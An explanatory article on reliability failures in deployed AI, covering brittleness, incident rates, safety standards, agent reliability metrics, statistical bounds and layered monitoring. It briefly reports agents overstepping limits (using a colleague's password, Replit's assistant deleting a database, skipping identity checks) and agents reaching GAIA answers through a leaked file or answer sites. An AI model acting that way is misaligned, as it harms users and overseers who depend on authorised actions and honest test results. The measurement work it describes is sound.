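# How reliability failures in deployed AI systems are observed, reported and counted

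## What makes a deployed AI system brittle or untrustworthy?

AI systems now steer cars, answer customers' questions and change software, often without a person approving each output before it takes effect. Automated deployment means real use of this kind, including use that a person only supervises. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, no employee had checked the answer first.

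People who study failures in deployed AI systems borrow much of their vocabulary from reliability engineering, the discipline that estimates how long machines work before they break. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies that discipline to the whole system in use, including the data, software tools and human oversight, rather than to the model alone. These systems are often called brittle, meaning that they work well within some bounds and fail readily beyond them. They are also often called untrustworthy, a broader complaint that is not always about wrong answers.

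### Failures, incidents and rates

A system fails when it does not do what its job requires, as when a driverless car runs a stop sign. At an empty junction, the failure harms nobody and may leave no record. If a cyclist has to swerve, it is a near miss. If the car hits the cyclist, it is an incident, an event in which a system's use or malfunction causes harm. Incidents can also happen without a failure, since a car that correctly brakes hard for a child can still injure a passenger.

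How often a system fails is separate from how severe its failures are. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations. Suppose one system makes a $10 mistake once in every hundred tasks, and another makes a $10,000 mistake once in every hundred thousand. Both cost ten cents per task on average, but the first system's fault will show within a day or so, while the second can complete tens of thousands of tasks without a mistake. AI agents are systems built on a language model that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps. Pan and colleagues consider it common for most of an agent's failures to do little harm and a few to be catastrophic.

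A count of incidents means little without the exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Dividing the count by the exposure gives the incident rate:

- Fleet A: 10 crashes in 1 million miles, or 10 per million miles.
- Fleet B: 30 crashes in 10 million miles, or 3 per million miles.

Fleet B has three times as many crashes as Fleet A but less than a third of the crash rate. Real records show similar reversals. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode, which are not crashes) from California road tests by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the four companies by total disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. A car's odometer records its mileage. The equivalent for an AI agent would be hours of work or calls to a software tool, and public records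 seldom include either.

### Reliability, robustness and trust

Reliability is how dependably a system does its job over time and repeated use, under stated conditions. Those conditions, called its operating bounds, are the roads, weather, patients or tasks that its designers had in mind. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, specified operating conditions and documented evidence. A new prompt, model or tool can invalidate evidence from tests of the previous configuration.

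Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when its inputs, tools or surroundings change. Engineers often describe such changes as distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. A brittle system lacks robustness but performs well within certain bounds, so the term does not fit a system that performs badly everywhere.

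A system can easily be reliable without being robust, or the reverse. Imagine a warehouse robot that handles boxes for a year under electric light without dropping one, then drops every third box on the first day somebody opens the roof blinds. It was brittle because it was reliable only under narrow conditions. Another robot that drops one box in ten in any light is robust to changes in lighting but unreliable.

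Trustworthiness requires more than an accuracy score can measure. A trustworthy system earns reliance by performing dependably, staying within what its users have authorised, and giving them evidence of both. For example, an AI agent told to repair a piece of software might do so correctly but use a colleague's password without permission. The agent would be untrustworthy even though its output was accurate. Pan and colleagues treat such breaches as failures of "agentic conduct" and include unauthorised actions in their definition of failure. By the same logic, they count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person.

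The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses somewhat different categories. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it suits its intended use and works dependably. It should be safe, and secure enough to withstand attacks and unexpected events. The people responsible for it should answer for its results and share information about it, and users should be able to learn how it reached an output and what that output means. It should also protect privacy and be fair. Validity and reliability are necessary for the other six. NIST includes robustness under validity and reliability, and expects a robust system both to perform consistently and to minimize potential harm to people in unexpected settings.

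Authority is not one of the seven headings, though several relate to it. That matters more for agents, which act, than for the classifiers and scoring systems that preceded them. NIST is now revising the framework. According to the notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction does not change the definitions of reliability and robustness.

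### The expert systems of the 1980s

AI systems have been called brittle since at least the heyday of expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge, typically as hundreds of if-then rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) observed that hardly any of them had common sense, and that this made them "brittle". He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned, and that they usually did not recognise their own limitations.

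McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. In its intended use, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But if the user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first, because MYCIN had no rule for treating the diarrhoea and gave no sign that anything was missing.

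Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described brittleness as a general flaw of large software, which fails on problems its builders did not foresee. Their remedy was a decade-long project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that programs could use. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, gave brittleness a lasting image: expert systems operate on a high plateau of competence and "fall off precipitously" at its edge. A program for diagnosing skin disease might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. People fall too, they wrote, but from a broader plateau and more gracefully, because they can draw on more general knowledge. An engineer who does not recognise a circuit still knows some electronics and, if that fails, can switch the circuit off and on again.

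### Failure rates inside the bounds

Calling a system brittle implies that it works well within its bounds and breaks readily outside them. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) disputed both claims about neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following written rules. Lohn argued that they did not work well enough within their bounds to fit the description, and that their performance declined gradually outside them.

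His yardstick for the first claim came from safety engineering. Industries that certify critical equipment sort its functions into safety integrity levels, which work roughly as tolerated failure rates. In cars, the level depends on how severe an injury could be, how likely the dangerous situation is, and how easily someone could control it. Only the worst combination of the three earns the strictest level. An airbag that inflates without cause belongs there, while the loss of both rear lights belongs at the bottom of the scale. Lohn gives approximate rates for several standards:

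| Standard | Strictest level | Least strict level with a stated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software (DO-178C) | 1 failure in 1 billion hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours |
| General industry (IEC 61508), continuous use | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| General industry (IEC 61508), occasional use | 1 in 10,000 uses | 1 in 10 uses |

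Lohn concedes that the figures are a rough guide. According to the aviation standard, nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error the way engineers quantify hardware wear.

Against this scale he set image classification, at the time one of AI's most celebrated successes. The best programs of 2020 named the object in a photograph correctly on the first guess somewhat less than 90% of the time, and had the right answer among five guesses in the upper 90s of percent. An error rate above one in a hundred reaches only the lowest level for occasional use. For continuous use the position is far worse. Suppose a camera system classifies ten images a second and may fail at most once in a thousand hours, the laxest rate in aviation:

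- 10 images × 3,600 seconds × 1,000 hours = 36 million images.
- One error in 36 million is an error rate of about 0.000003%, so the system needs an accuracy of about 99.999997%.

At 36,000 classifications an hour, a classifier that is right 98% of the time would make 720 errors an hour. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would still leave 36. The least strict automotive safety level is a thousand times stricter than that. Models have improved a good deal since 2020, but a gain that looks large on a leaderboard can still be small compared with what such a level requires.

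The comparison may be unfair for two reasons. First, as Lohn noted, the image classifiers already outperformed people on the same test. He answered that critical industries had spent a century designing their equipment and procedures around fallible humans and had done nothing comparable for fallible AI. Second, the calculation counts every misread image as a system failure, although a car that misreads one frame captures another a tenth of a second later. Safety levels apply to a whole function, such as braking, not to each part that contributes to it.

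### Safe systems from less reliable parts

Engineers routinely build systems that are more dependable than their components. Suppose two sensors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and either can do the job alone. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a million. The automotive standard applies this principle by allowing two components of the second-lowest level to together satisfy the strictest level, provided they are redundant and properly independent.

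Besides using duplication, a designer can give a person the chance to intervene or can limit the conditions in which the system operates, for example by keeping driverless cars to dry and sunny places. Both methods have drawbacks. Human intervention helps most in driver assistance, where software steers and brakes but a driver must watch the road and take over when needed. Lohn points out that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. With nobody to take over, faults that a driver could have controlled become uncontrollable, so the same function needs a stricter safety level.

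Redundancy depends on components failing independently, and that independence is easily lost. If two sensors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If just one in ten of each sensor's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as fog or a shared power supply, that chance rises to about one in ten thousand. Adding the second sensor then reduces the risk of losing all sensing about tenfold, instead of a thousandfold.

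AI components are especially prone to failing together, because copies of a model share its weaknesses. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents running on the same model had a strong tendency to do so. They conclude that nobody should multiply the reliabilities of such components without evidence that the failures are independent. Asking a second copy to check the first one's work may therefore add little. A checking stage with no new information only reprocesses what the earlier stage supplied, and it can lose details in the handover. In a densely connected group of agents, redundancy can even reinforce a false consensus. Lohn saw a related problem in vehicle fleets that run identical software. They lack the variety among human drivers, which gives some protection against everyone making the same mistake on the same day, but engineers can test one copy in depth on behalf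 of all.

A system can also fail without any single part failing. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Adding a second language model would not have prevented this failure.

### What happens outside the bounds

Unfamiliar conditions are a common source of shared failure, so Lohn's second dispute, over whether neural networks decline gradually or suddenly as conditions worsen, is the more consequential one. Operators may have time to notice a gradual decline, but perhaps not a sudden one.

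Lohn tested five image classifiers that were standard at the time: VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50. He altered a thousand random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, in ten ways at ten strengths each. The alterations included three kinds of blur, three kinds of visual noise, darkening, brightening and patches that hid part of the picture. He did not retrain the networks. Under one type of blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the blur increased, then levelled off well above random guessing. Many small patches, such as snow might cause, reduced accuracy more than a single large patch covering about the same area. Inception coped comparatively well with noise but poorly with changes in brightness, which affected the two VGG networks less.

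These results support a weaker claim than "not brittle". Lohn reported that some declines were gradual and others more sudden. He used a milder range for two of the three kinds of noise because the networks struggled at strengths that people could still cope with. He did not run his own comparison with humans, which he said would take a large study.

For speech, Lohn relied on published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-to-text system. On one set of clear read-aloud recordings, the system got 3.1% of words wrong and people got 5.0% wrong. On real recordings with background noise, the system got 21.6% wrong and people got 11.8% wrong. Lohn called the two declines comparable in magnitude, which seems generous because the system's error rate grew about sevenfold while the human rate slightly more than doubled. The developers may also have trained the system on similar accents and noise, in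 which case the recordings were not far outside its bounds.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, compared 21 networks with 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image corruption. They rated each corrupted picture from 0 (no visible change) to 1 (all visual information gone) and measured accuracy across the whole scale, whereas earlier benchmarks had sampled only a few preset strengths. For one type of blur, the best-known benchmark covered only 56% of the scale. Over the full range, no network matched human accuracy, and the gap was widest for blur. A few networks beat people in some cases, such as on pictures with very heavy noise.

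The shapes of the curves are relevant to the old image of the plateau. Under one kind of noise, a network stayed close to human accuracy until about 0.8 on the scale, then dropped rapidly to far below a smaller network of the same family. That looks more like the 1987 description than the 2020 one. But Shen and colleagues found that human accuracy also had a turning point, declining slowly at first and then faster, so people's decline is not entirely graceful either.

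All of these curves show average accuracy, which can fall smoothly even when the result for each photograph changes abruptly. For a single photograph, the classifier's first guess is either right or wrong. Suppose each of a thousand photographs has its own strength of blur at which the guess flips from right to wrong, and these flipping points are spread evenly over the range. Average accuracy then falls in a straight line, although every photograph failed in one step. Lohn's gentle slopes are therefore compatible with abrupt failure on every image. The slope is the right thing to measure for a certifier who wants to know how many errors to expect in light snow, but a passenger can learn very little from it about whether the system will recognize the particular pedestrian crossing ahead.

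*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) makes a similar distinction. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy under a set of ordinary disturbances, such as frost or blur. Adversarial robustness is its lowest accuracy under small changes, within a fixed limit, that someone tailors to the classifier. A classifier can therefore have high corruption robustness but low adversarial robustness.

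Failures can also concentrate in one kind of input. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) measured a network's accuracy separately for each of the ten types of object in a common test set. Under frost and pixelation, accuracy fell significantly more for one type than for the others. Under random noise, the network labelled many pictures of other types as one particular type, so its accuracy on that type looked excellent.

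Language models show the same unevenness on text. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered mathematics problems step by step and recorded where each model collapsed. Every model got worse, though the stronger ones coped well with rewording that kept the meaning. The point of collapse depended on the kind of change, so no single limit described a model. The tests also included questions that have no answer, on the principle that a reliable system should refuse them or flag the problem, which MYCIN would not have done.

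Small typing errors in a prompt can make a model fail. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a stray space inside a word of the prompt led models to put the same space in their code, which then failed to run correctly although its logic was sound. Adding padding to mathematics questions considerably worsened Qwen-32B's performance, while Llama-3.3-70B's stayed comparatively steady and improved under some of the changes.

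More capable models are not reliably less brittle. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the output of short programs, then altered the inputs or rewrote the programs without changing what they did. Most scores fell a little, but the score of GPT-5.2, the frontier model in the test, fell substantially. When the prompts were revised to help with programs that end in an error, the other models' scores on the original questions rose and GPT-5.2's fell.

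## How is reliability measured beyond an average success rate?

Developers usually report an AI agent's performance on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, as the percentage of tasks it completed. Suppose two agents both score 70% on ten tasks. The steady agent passes the same seven tasks on every attempt and always fails the other three. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of passing each task on each attempt.

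An operator could find the steady agent's three bad tasks, give them to staff, and leave the agent alone with the rest. No such division works for the erratic agent, because any task may fail on the next attempt. It is the better choice only where failures are easy to spot and retries are cheap:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| At least one pass in five attempts | 70% | 99.8% |
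| Five passes in five attempts | 70% | 17% |

If an agent has probability p of passing a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of passing all k attempts is pᵏ, known as pass^k. Its chance of passing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, known as pass@k. With p = 0.7 and k = 5, pass^k is 0.168 and pass@k is 0.998. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes pass@k as showing whether retries can rescue a task, and pass^k as showing whether success is reproducible. Analysts have to calculate both for each task before averaging across tasks. An agent that always passes the same seven tasks in ten has a pass^5 of 70%, but putting its overall 70% success rate into the formula would give 17%.

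An average success rate can also rise between versions while performance on some tasks falls. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on 104 simulated bank-support tasks. Its average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its pass rate fell on 28 of the tasks, so a bank whose customers mostly bring those problems could get worse results after the training. Some of those drops were probably noise, since chance could readily explain more than half of all the changes, up or down.

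Two systems with the same score can fail on different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). The 39 tasks involved reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code. Both combinations completed 82.1% of the tasks, but on 12 of the 39, one passed and the other failed.

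### Twelve metrics in four groups

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller set of measurements. Its four dimensions come from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car making, and each is meant to be independent of how capable an agent is. The paper first circulated in February 2026 and was revised for a machine-learning conference later that year.

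| Dimension | Metric | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Pass or fail across repeated runs of a task |
| | Trajectory, by distribution | How often each type of action occurs in each run |
| | Trajectory, by sequence | The order of the actions in each run |
| | Resources | Cost, time and tool calls across runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with and without tool failures |
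| | Environment | Accuracy before and after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on the original and on reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and confidence on failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence on each task and its result |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
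| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they occur |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and record the share of runs that passed, p. The score is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16.

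The formula gives an agent that consistently fails a task the same score as one that consistently succeeds. On the leaderboard in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents. That is reasonable for a measure meant to be separate from accuracy, but readers should not rely on it alone.

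The February preprint used a different formula, which mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result. An agent that passed four runs in five therefore got no more credit than one that passed two. Outside readers spotted the error, and the researchers replaced the formula.

Even the corrected version overstates consistency when runs are few. If the true value is C and testers run each task K times, the expected score is C + (1 − C)/K. With five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.33 on average instead of 0.16, and an agent that passed or failed at random would score 0.2 instead of 0. Operators usually want to know about future runs, but Princeton University explains that the metric describes past runs and does not estimate future ones.

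Robustness is a ratio:

- robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1.

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests has a robustness score of 0.9, and so does one whose rate falls from 20% to 18%. The agent with the highest robustness score on the leaderboard, 0.99, completes only half its tasks.

Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence is any guide to its success. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two. With c for the confidence, and y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is:

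- 1 − the mean of (c − y)² over all tasks.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. The first reports 70% confidence every time, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. It scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79. The second reports 95% confidence on the tasks it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong, and scores 0.97.

That 0.79 is a useful benchmark because an agent can get it by reporting its average success rate as its confidence on every task. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard completes 80.0% of tasks and has a Brier score of 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 80% confidence every time. Its discrimination score is 0.54, close to what guessing would give.

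The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources. The predictability score is the Brier score alone.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for how much harm an agent does when it breaks a rule or makes an error. They subtract from 1 the same measure of risk that Pan and colleagues use:

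- safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation).

A violation counts even if no harm follows. For example, an airline's agent might skip the identity check for a caller who turns out to be the real account holder. This still counts because skipping the check would also give account access to a thief who had guessed the booking number.

The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because the violations that matter most are rare, and an average would hide them. For example, an agent that causes a catastrophe, with the maximum severity of 1, in one task out of a hundred has a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If its overall reliability was 0.84, adding safety to the average as a fourth equal part would raise the total to 0.88. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint that an agent must meet whatever its other scores.

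This does not fully solve the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. Violations get a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so one catastrophe in a hundred tasks produces the same score, 0.99, as four minor breaches. Yet losing a database can do more than four times as much harm as a clerical error. The weights also depend on a language model, GPT-4o, which read the record of each run and rated any errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions put the exposure of personal data at 6 to 8, which the final metric counts as medium. The two underlying metrics, which measure how often rules are broken and how severely, are more informative than their product.

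### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

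Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero where the model allowed it. Some variation remained because of hardware rounding and changes in server load. The team also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In other tests, it simulated tool failures and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

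Accuracy rose steadily over roughly two years of releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Results differed a good deal between the dimensions:

- **Consistency** improved least. Agents often failed tasks they had passed on another run. They chose similar types of action each time but in a different order, and on GAIA their costs varied widely. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.
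- **Robustness** to tool failures and format changes was already near the maximum for most models. Rewording the instructions still caused trouble, mostly on GAIA, and some models suffered much more than others.
- **Calibration** improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, though every model remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and some of the newest models got worse. On τ-bench it generally improved, but for most models discarding the least confident answers still worked no better than discarding answers at random.
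- **Safety** violations became less common. Wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent kind in every model.

Four of the 15 models joined the study after the preprint: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. GPT-5.5's results also varied with the task. On Princeton University's *Agent* page, its accuracy was 62.8% and its consistency 0.61 on one benchmark, compared with 79.5% and 0.84 on the other.

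Nadgir and colleagues applied four of the metrics to five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on their 39 tasks. These agents passed 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, the opposite of the overconfidence on τ-bench. Their confidence fell as more commands failed, although the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. No model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

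In the same tests, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. At high accuracy this is largely arithmetic, so it need not contradict the finding that the two properties are separate. An agent with average success a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0.16 at 70% and 0.74 at 93%. Some people therefore argue that reliability need not be measured separately, because capable enough models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Their reply holds for GAIA but is weaker for a benchmark that agents have nearly mastered.

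### Objections to the weights and the benchmarks

Equal weighting suits few uses. A team that wants new ideas from an agent may prefer varied answers, while an auditor may need the same steps in the same order every time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users change the weights or drop metrics that do not apply. A single total also hides large differences. Two agents on the leaderboard tie at 0.80 overall, but one has an outcome consistency of 0.69 and the other 0.55. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps the metrics separate instead of combining them, and has testers set a minimum for acceptance before testing begins.

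The weighting also accounts for part of the main finding, the gap between progress in accuracy and progress in reliability. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and 12 of the 15 agents already score 0.92 or more on it, so that third had little room to rise. Accuracy on the leaderboard, by contrast, ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The results for consistency and discrimination are better evidence than the overall score because neither was near its maximum.

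The high scores for handling tool failures may be weak evidence of how well the agents handle them. The test software was set to disrupt 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retried each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a lasting error would have reached the agent on only about 2% of calls.

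Before the final version, the team found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's correct answers, and that in many cases they had gone straight to a website that hosted them. A missing software component also made agents fail every GAIA task with an Excel file. The team fixed these faults. Broken tests can distort reliability scores in particular, because a task that no agent can pass counts as perfectly consistent.

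Results also depend on the scaffold, and the study used only one for each benchmark. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed 94.9% of tasks in one scaffold and 51.3% in another. An operator who changes the scaffold therefore can't safely assume that the published profile still applies.

Repeating the tasks in a test reduces the uncertainty about how an agent performs on them, but only adding tasks reduces the uncertainty about other work. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks run 20 times each. The standard error of the average was 2.5 percentage points when they treated all 400 results as independent, and 7.3 points when they allowed for differences between tasks. Similarly, running 26 tasks five times gives 130 results but still only 26 tasks. If an agent always passes 80% of those tasks and always fails the rest, the margin of error for similar work is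 about 15 percentage points either way, however often testers repeat the tasks.

Small differences in rank are weak evidence of a real difference between agents. The top six agents on the leaderboard have overall scores between 0.84 and 0.87. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which reanalysed several agent benchmarks, found that for many neighbouring models, the odds that one truly outranked the other were close to even.

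It is unclear whether these scores predict failures in real use. Rabanser and colleagues matched three public failures, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's database, to metrics that could have given a warning. But they did this in hindsight, from accounts of what happened. A proper test would require reliability scores and field records for the same products.

### Failure rate and time between failures

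Pass rates suit tasks with a clear beginning and end. For systems that run continuously, such as a car or a power plant's controls, engineers traditionally use a failure rate, calculated like an incident rate, or its inverse, the mean time between failures (MTBF).

Four failures in 2,000 hours give a failure rate of 0.002 per hour and a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 500 hours. If the failure rate λ is constant, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). For 500 hours that is e^(−1), or 37%, so the system will more likely than not fail before then, although people often take an MTBF of 500 hours to mean that it will run that long without trouble.

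Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) proposed using both measures for AI in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*. They count any departure from expected performance as a failure, so a chatbot that is online but giving wrong answers is "down". They class AI systems as repairable and say each repair should leave a system better than new, because developers intend every version to improve on the last. They also warn that a new release can introduce new weaknesses, and that distribution shift can quickly "age" a model that nobody has changed.

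Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical measures fit agents yet. Any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure and stated operating conditions, and a failure rate also needs a known mix of demands. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which one engineer would count as a failure and another would not. It may also meet websites, tools and requests that its designers never listed. Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics for use while the field works out those definitions.

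Frequent updates also cause difficulty, because the calculation assumes that the system stays the same while the hours accumulate. If the 2,000 hours above covered ten releases of 200 hours each, and all four failures happened in the seventh, the MTBF of 500 hours would not describe any release. The seventh would have an MTBF of 50 hours, and the others would have no failures. An operator running the tenth would have only 200 of those hours as direct evidence about it.

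Hours of operation from before an update can still count, but only if someone shows that the update did not affect the function in question. Pan and colleagues propose recording the version of the model and its tools with every failure so that analysts can compare failure rates before and after an update.

### When nothing has failed yet

For the tenth release, the MTBF would be 200 hours divided by zero, which has no value. Those 200 hours are still evidence, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose a system has the same unknown chance p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that leaves a 5% chance of a clean record:

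- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, n trials with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The rule also works for time or distance, so the tenth release, which ran for 200 hours without a failure, could still fail as often as once every 67 hours.

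With few trials the approximation is too high, and the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 45% for five trials. An agent that passes a task in all five trials, and so earns a perfect consistency score, might still fail that task almost half the time.

Rare harms take far more evidence to measure. Suppose an agent completes all 130 runs on τ-bench without a serious violation. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of serious violations would be about 2.3%. But the runs cover only 26 tasks, so the bound for new tasks of the same kind is closer to 11%. A test of this size can detect frequent serious damage but is too small to show that such damage is very rare.

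Showing by observation alone that a system meets the strictest aviation rate, one failure in a billion hours, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. A fleet of a thousand copies would need 340 years, assuming that each copy encountered different situations and nobody changed the software. Even the least strict aviation rate, one failure in a thousand hours, would take 3,000 hours without a failure, or four months of continuous running. An agent that is updated every month would never accumulate 3,000 hours on one version unless several copies ran at once.

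### Small counts

The rule of three applies only when no failures have occurred, but the same reasoning can be used after a few have. If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the chance of seeing exactly x failures is e^(−μ) × μˣ ÷ x!. For x = 0 this is e^(−μ), which is about 5% when μ is 3, as before.

The lower end of an exact 95% interval for the expected number is the value at which a count at least as high as the one observed would have a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the value at which a count no higher than the one observed would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing both ends by the exposure converts them to rates.

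| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

The upper limit for zero failures is 3.7 here, rather than the 3 given by the rule of three, because this interval leaves 2.5% at each end and the rule of three leaves all 5% at one end.

In the earlier imaginary example, Fleet A had 10 crashes in 1 million miles and Fleet B had 30 in 10 million. Fleet A's interval is 4.8 to 18.4 crashes per million miles, and Fleet B's is 2.0 to 4.3. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If Fleet A had driven only 100,000 miles and crashed once, its rate would still be 10 per million, but the interval would run from 0.3 to 56, so Fleet A could be far safer or far more dangerous than Fleet B.

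These intervals are too narrow if failures come in clusters, for instance when one faulty update or one week of fog causes several. Under the Poisson distribution, the variance of a count equals its mean. Pan and colleagues checked this in the California disengagement records and found that the variance was close to the predicted value for Cruise and Zoox, about twice that value for Waymo, and about three times for Pony AI. Waymo's disengagement rate appeared to fall by roughly 2% a month, and with the ordinary Poisson margin of error, the decline was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. After the researchers widened the margin to allow for clustering, they could not distinguish the decline from no change.

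## How do operators notice failures, and how well do human supervisors catch them?

An incident rate can include only failures that somebody notices. A driverless car that hits a wall leaves a dent and a sensor record, but a chatbot can invent a refund policy in a fluent reply that the server logs as a success. Operators therefore combine several detection methods, from automatic alarms to a person watching the system work.

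### Alarms, logs and complaints

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers usually monitor AI systems in layers. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs while the system is answering. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine whatever the filters flagged, and periodic log searches look for patterns the filters missed. These methods catch failures with a recognisable signature, such as an outage, a burst of errors or a forbidden topic, but they often miss answers that are simply wrong.

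Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The monitors probably missed a larger share, because that figure excludes incidents nobody noticed.

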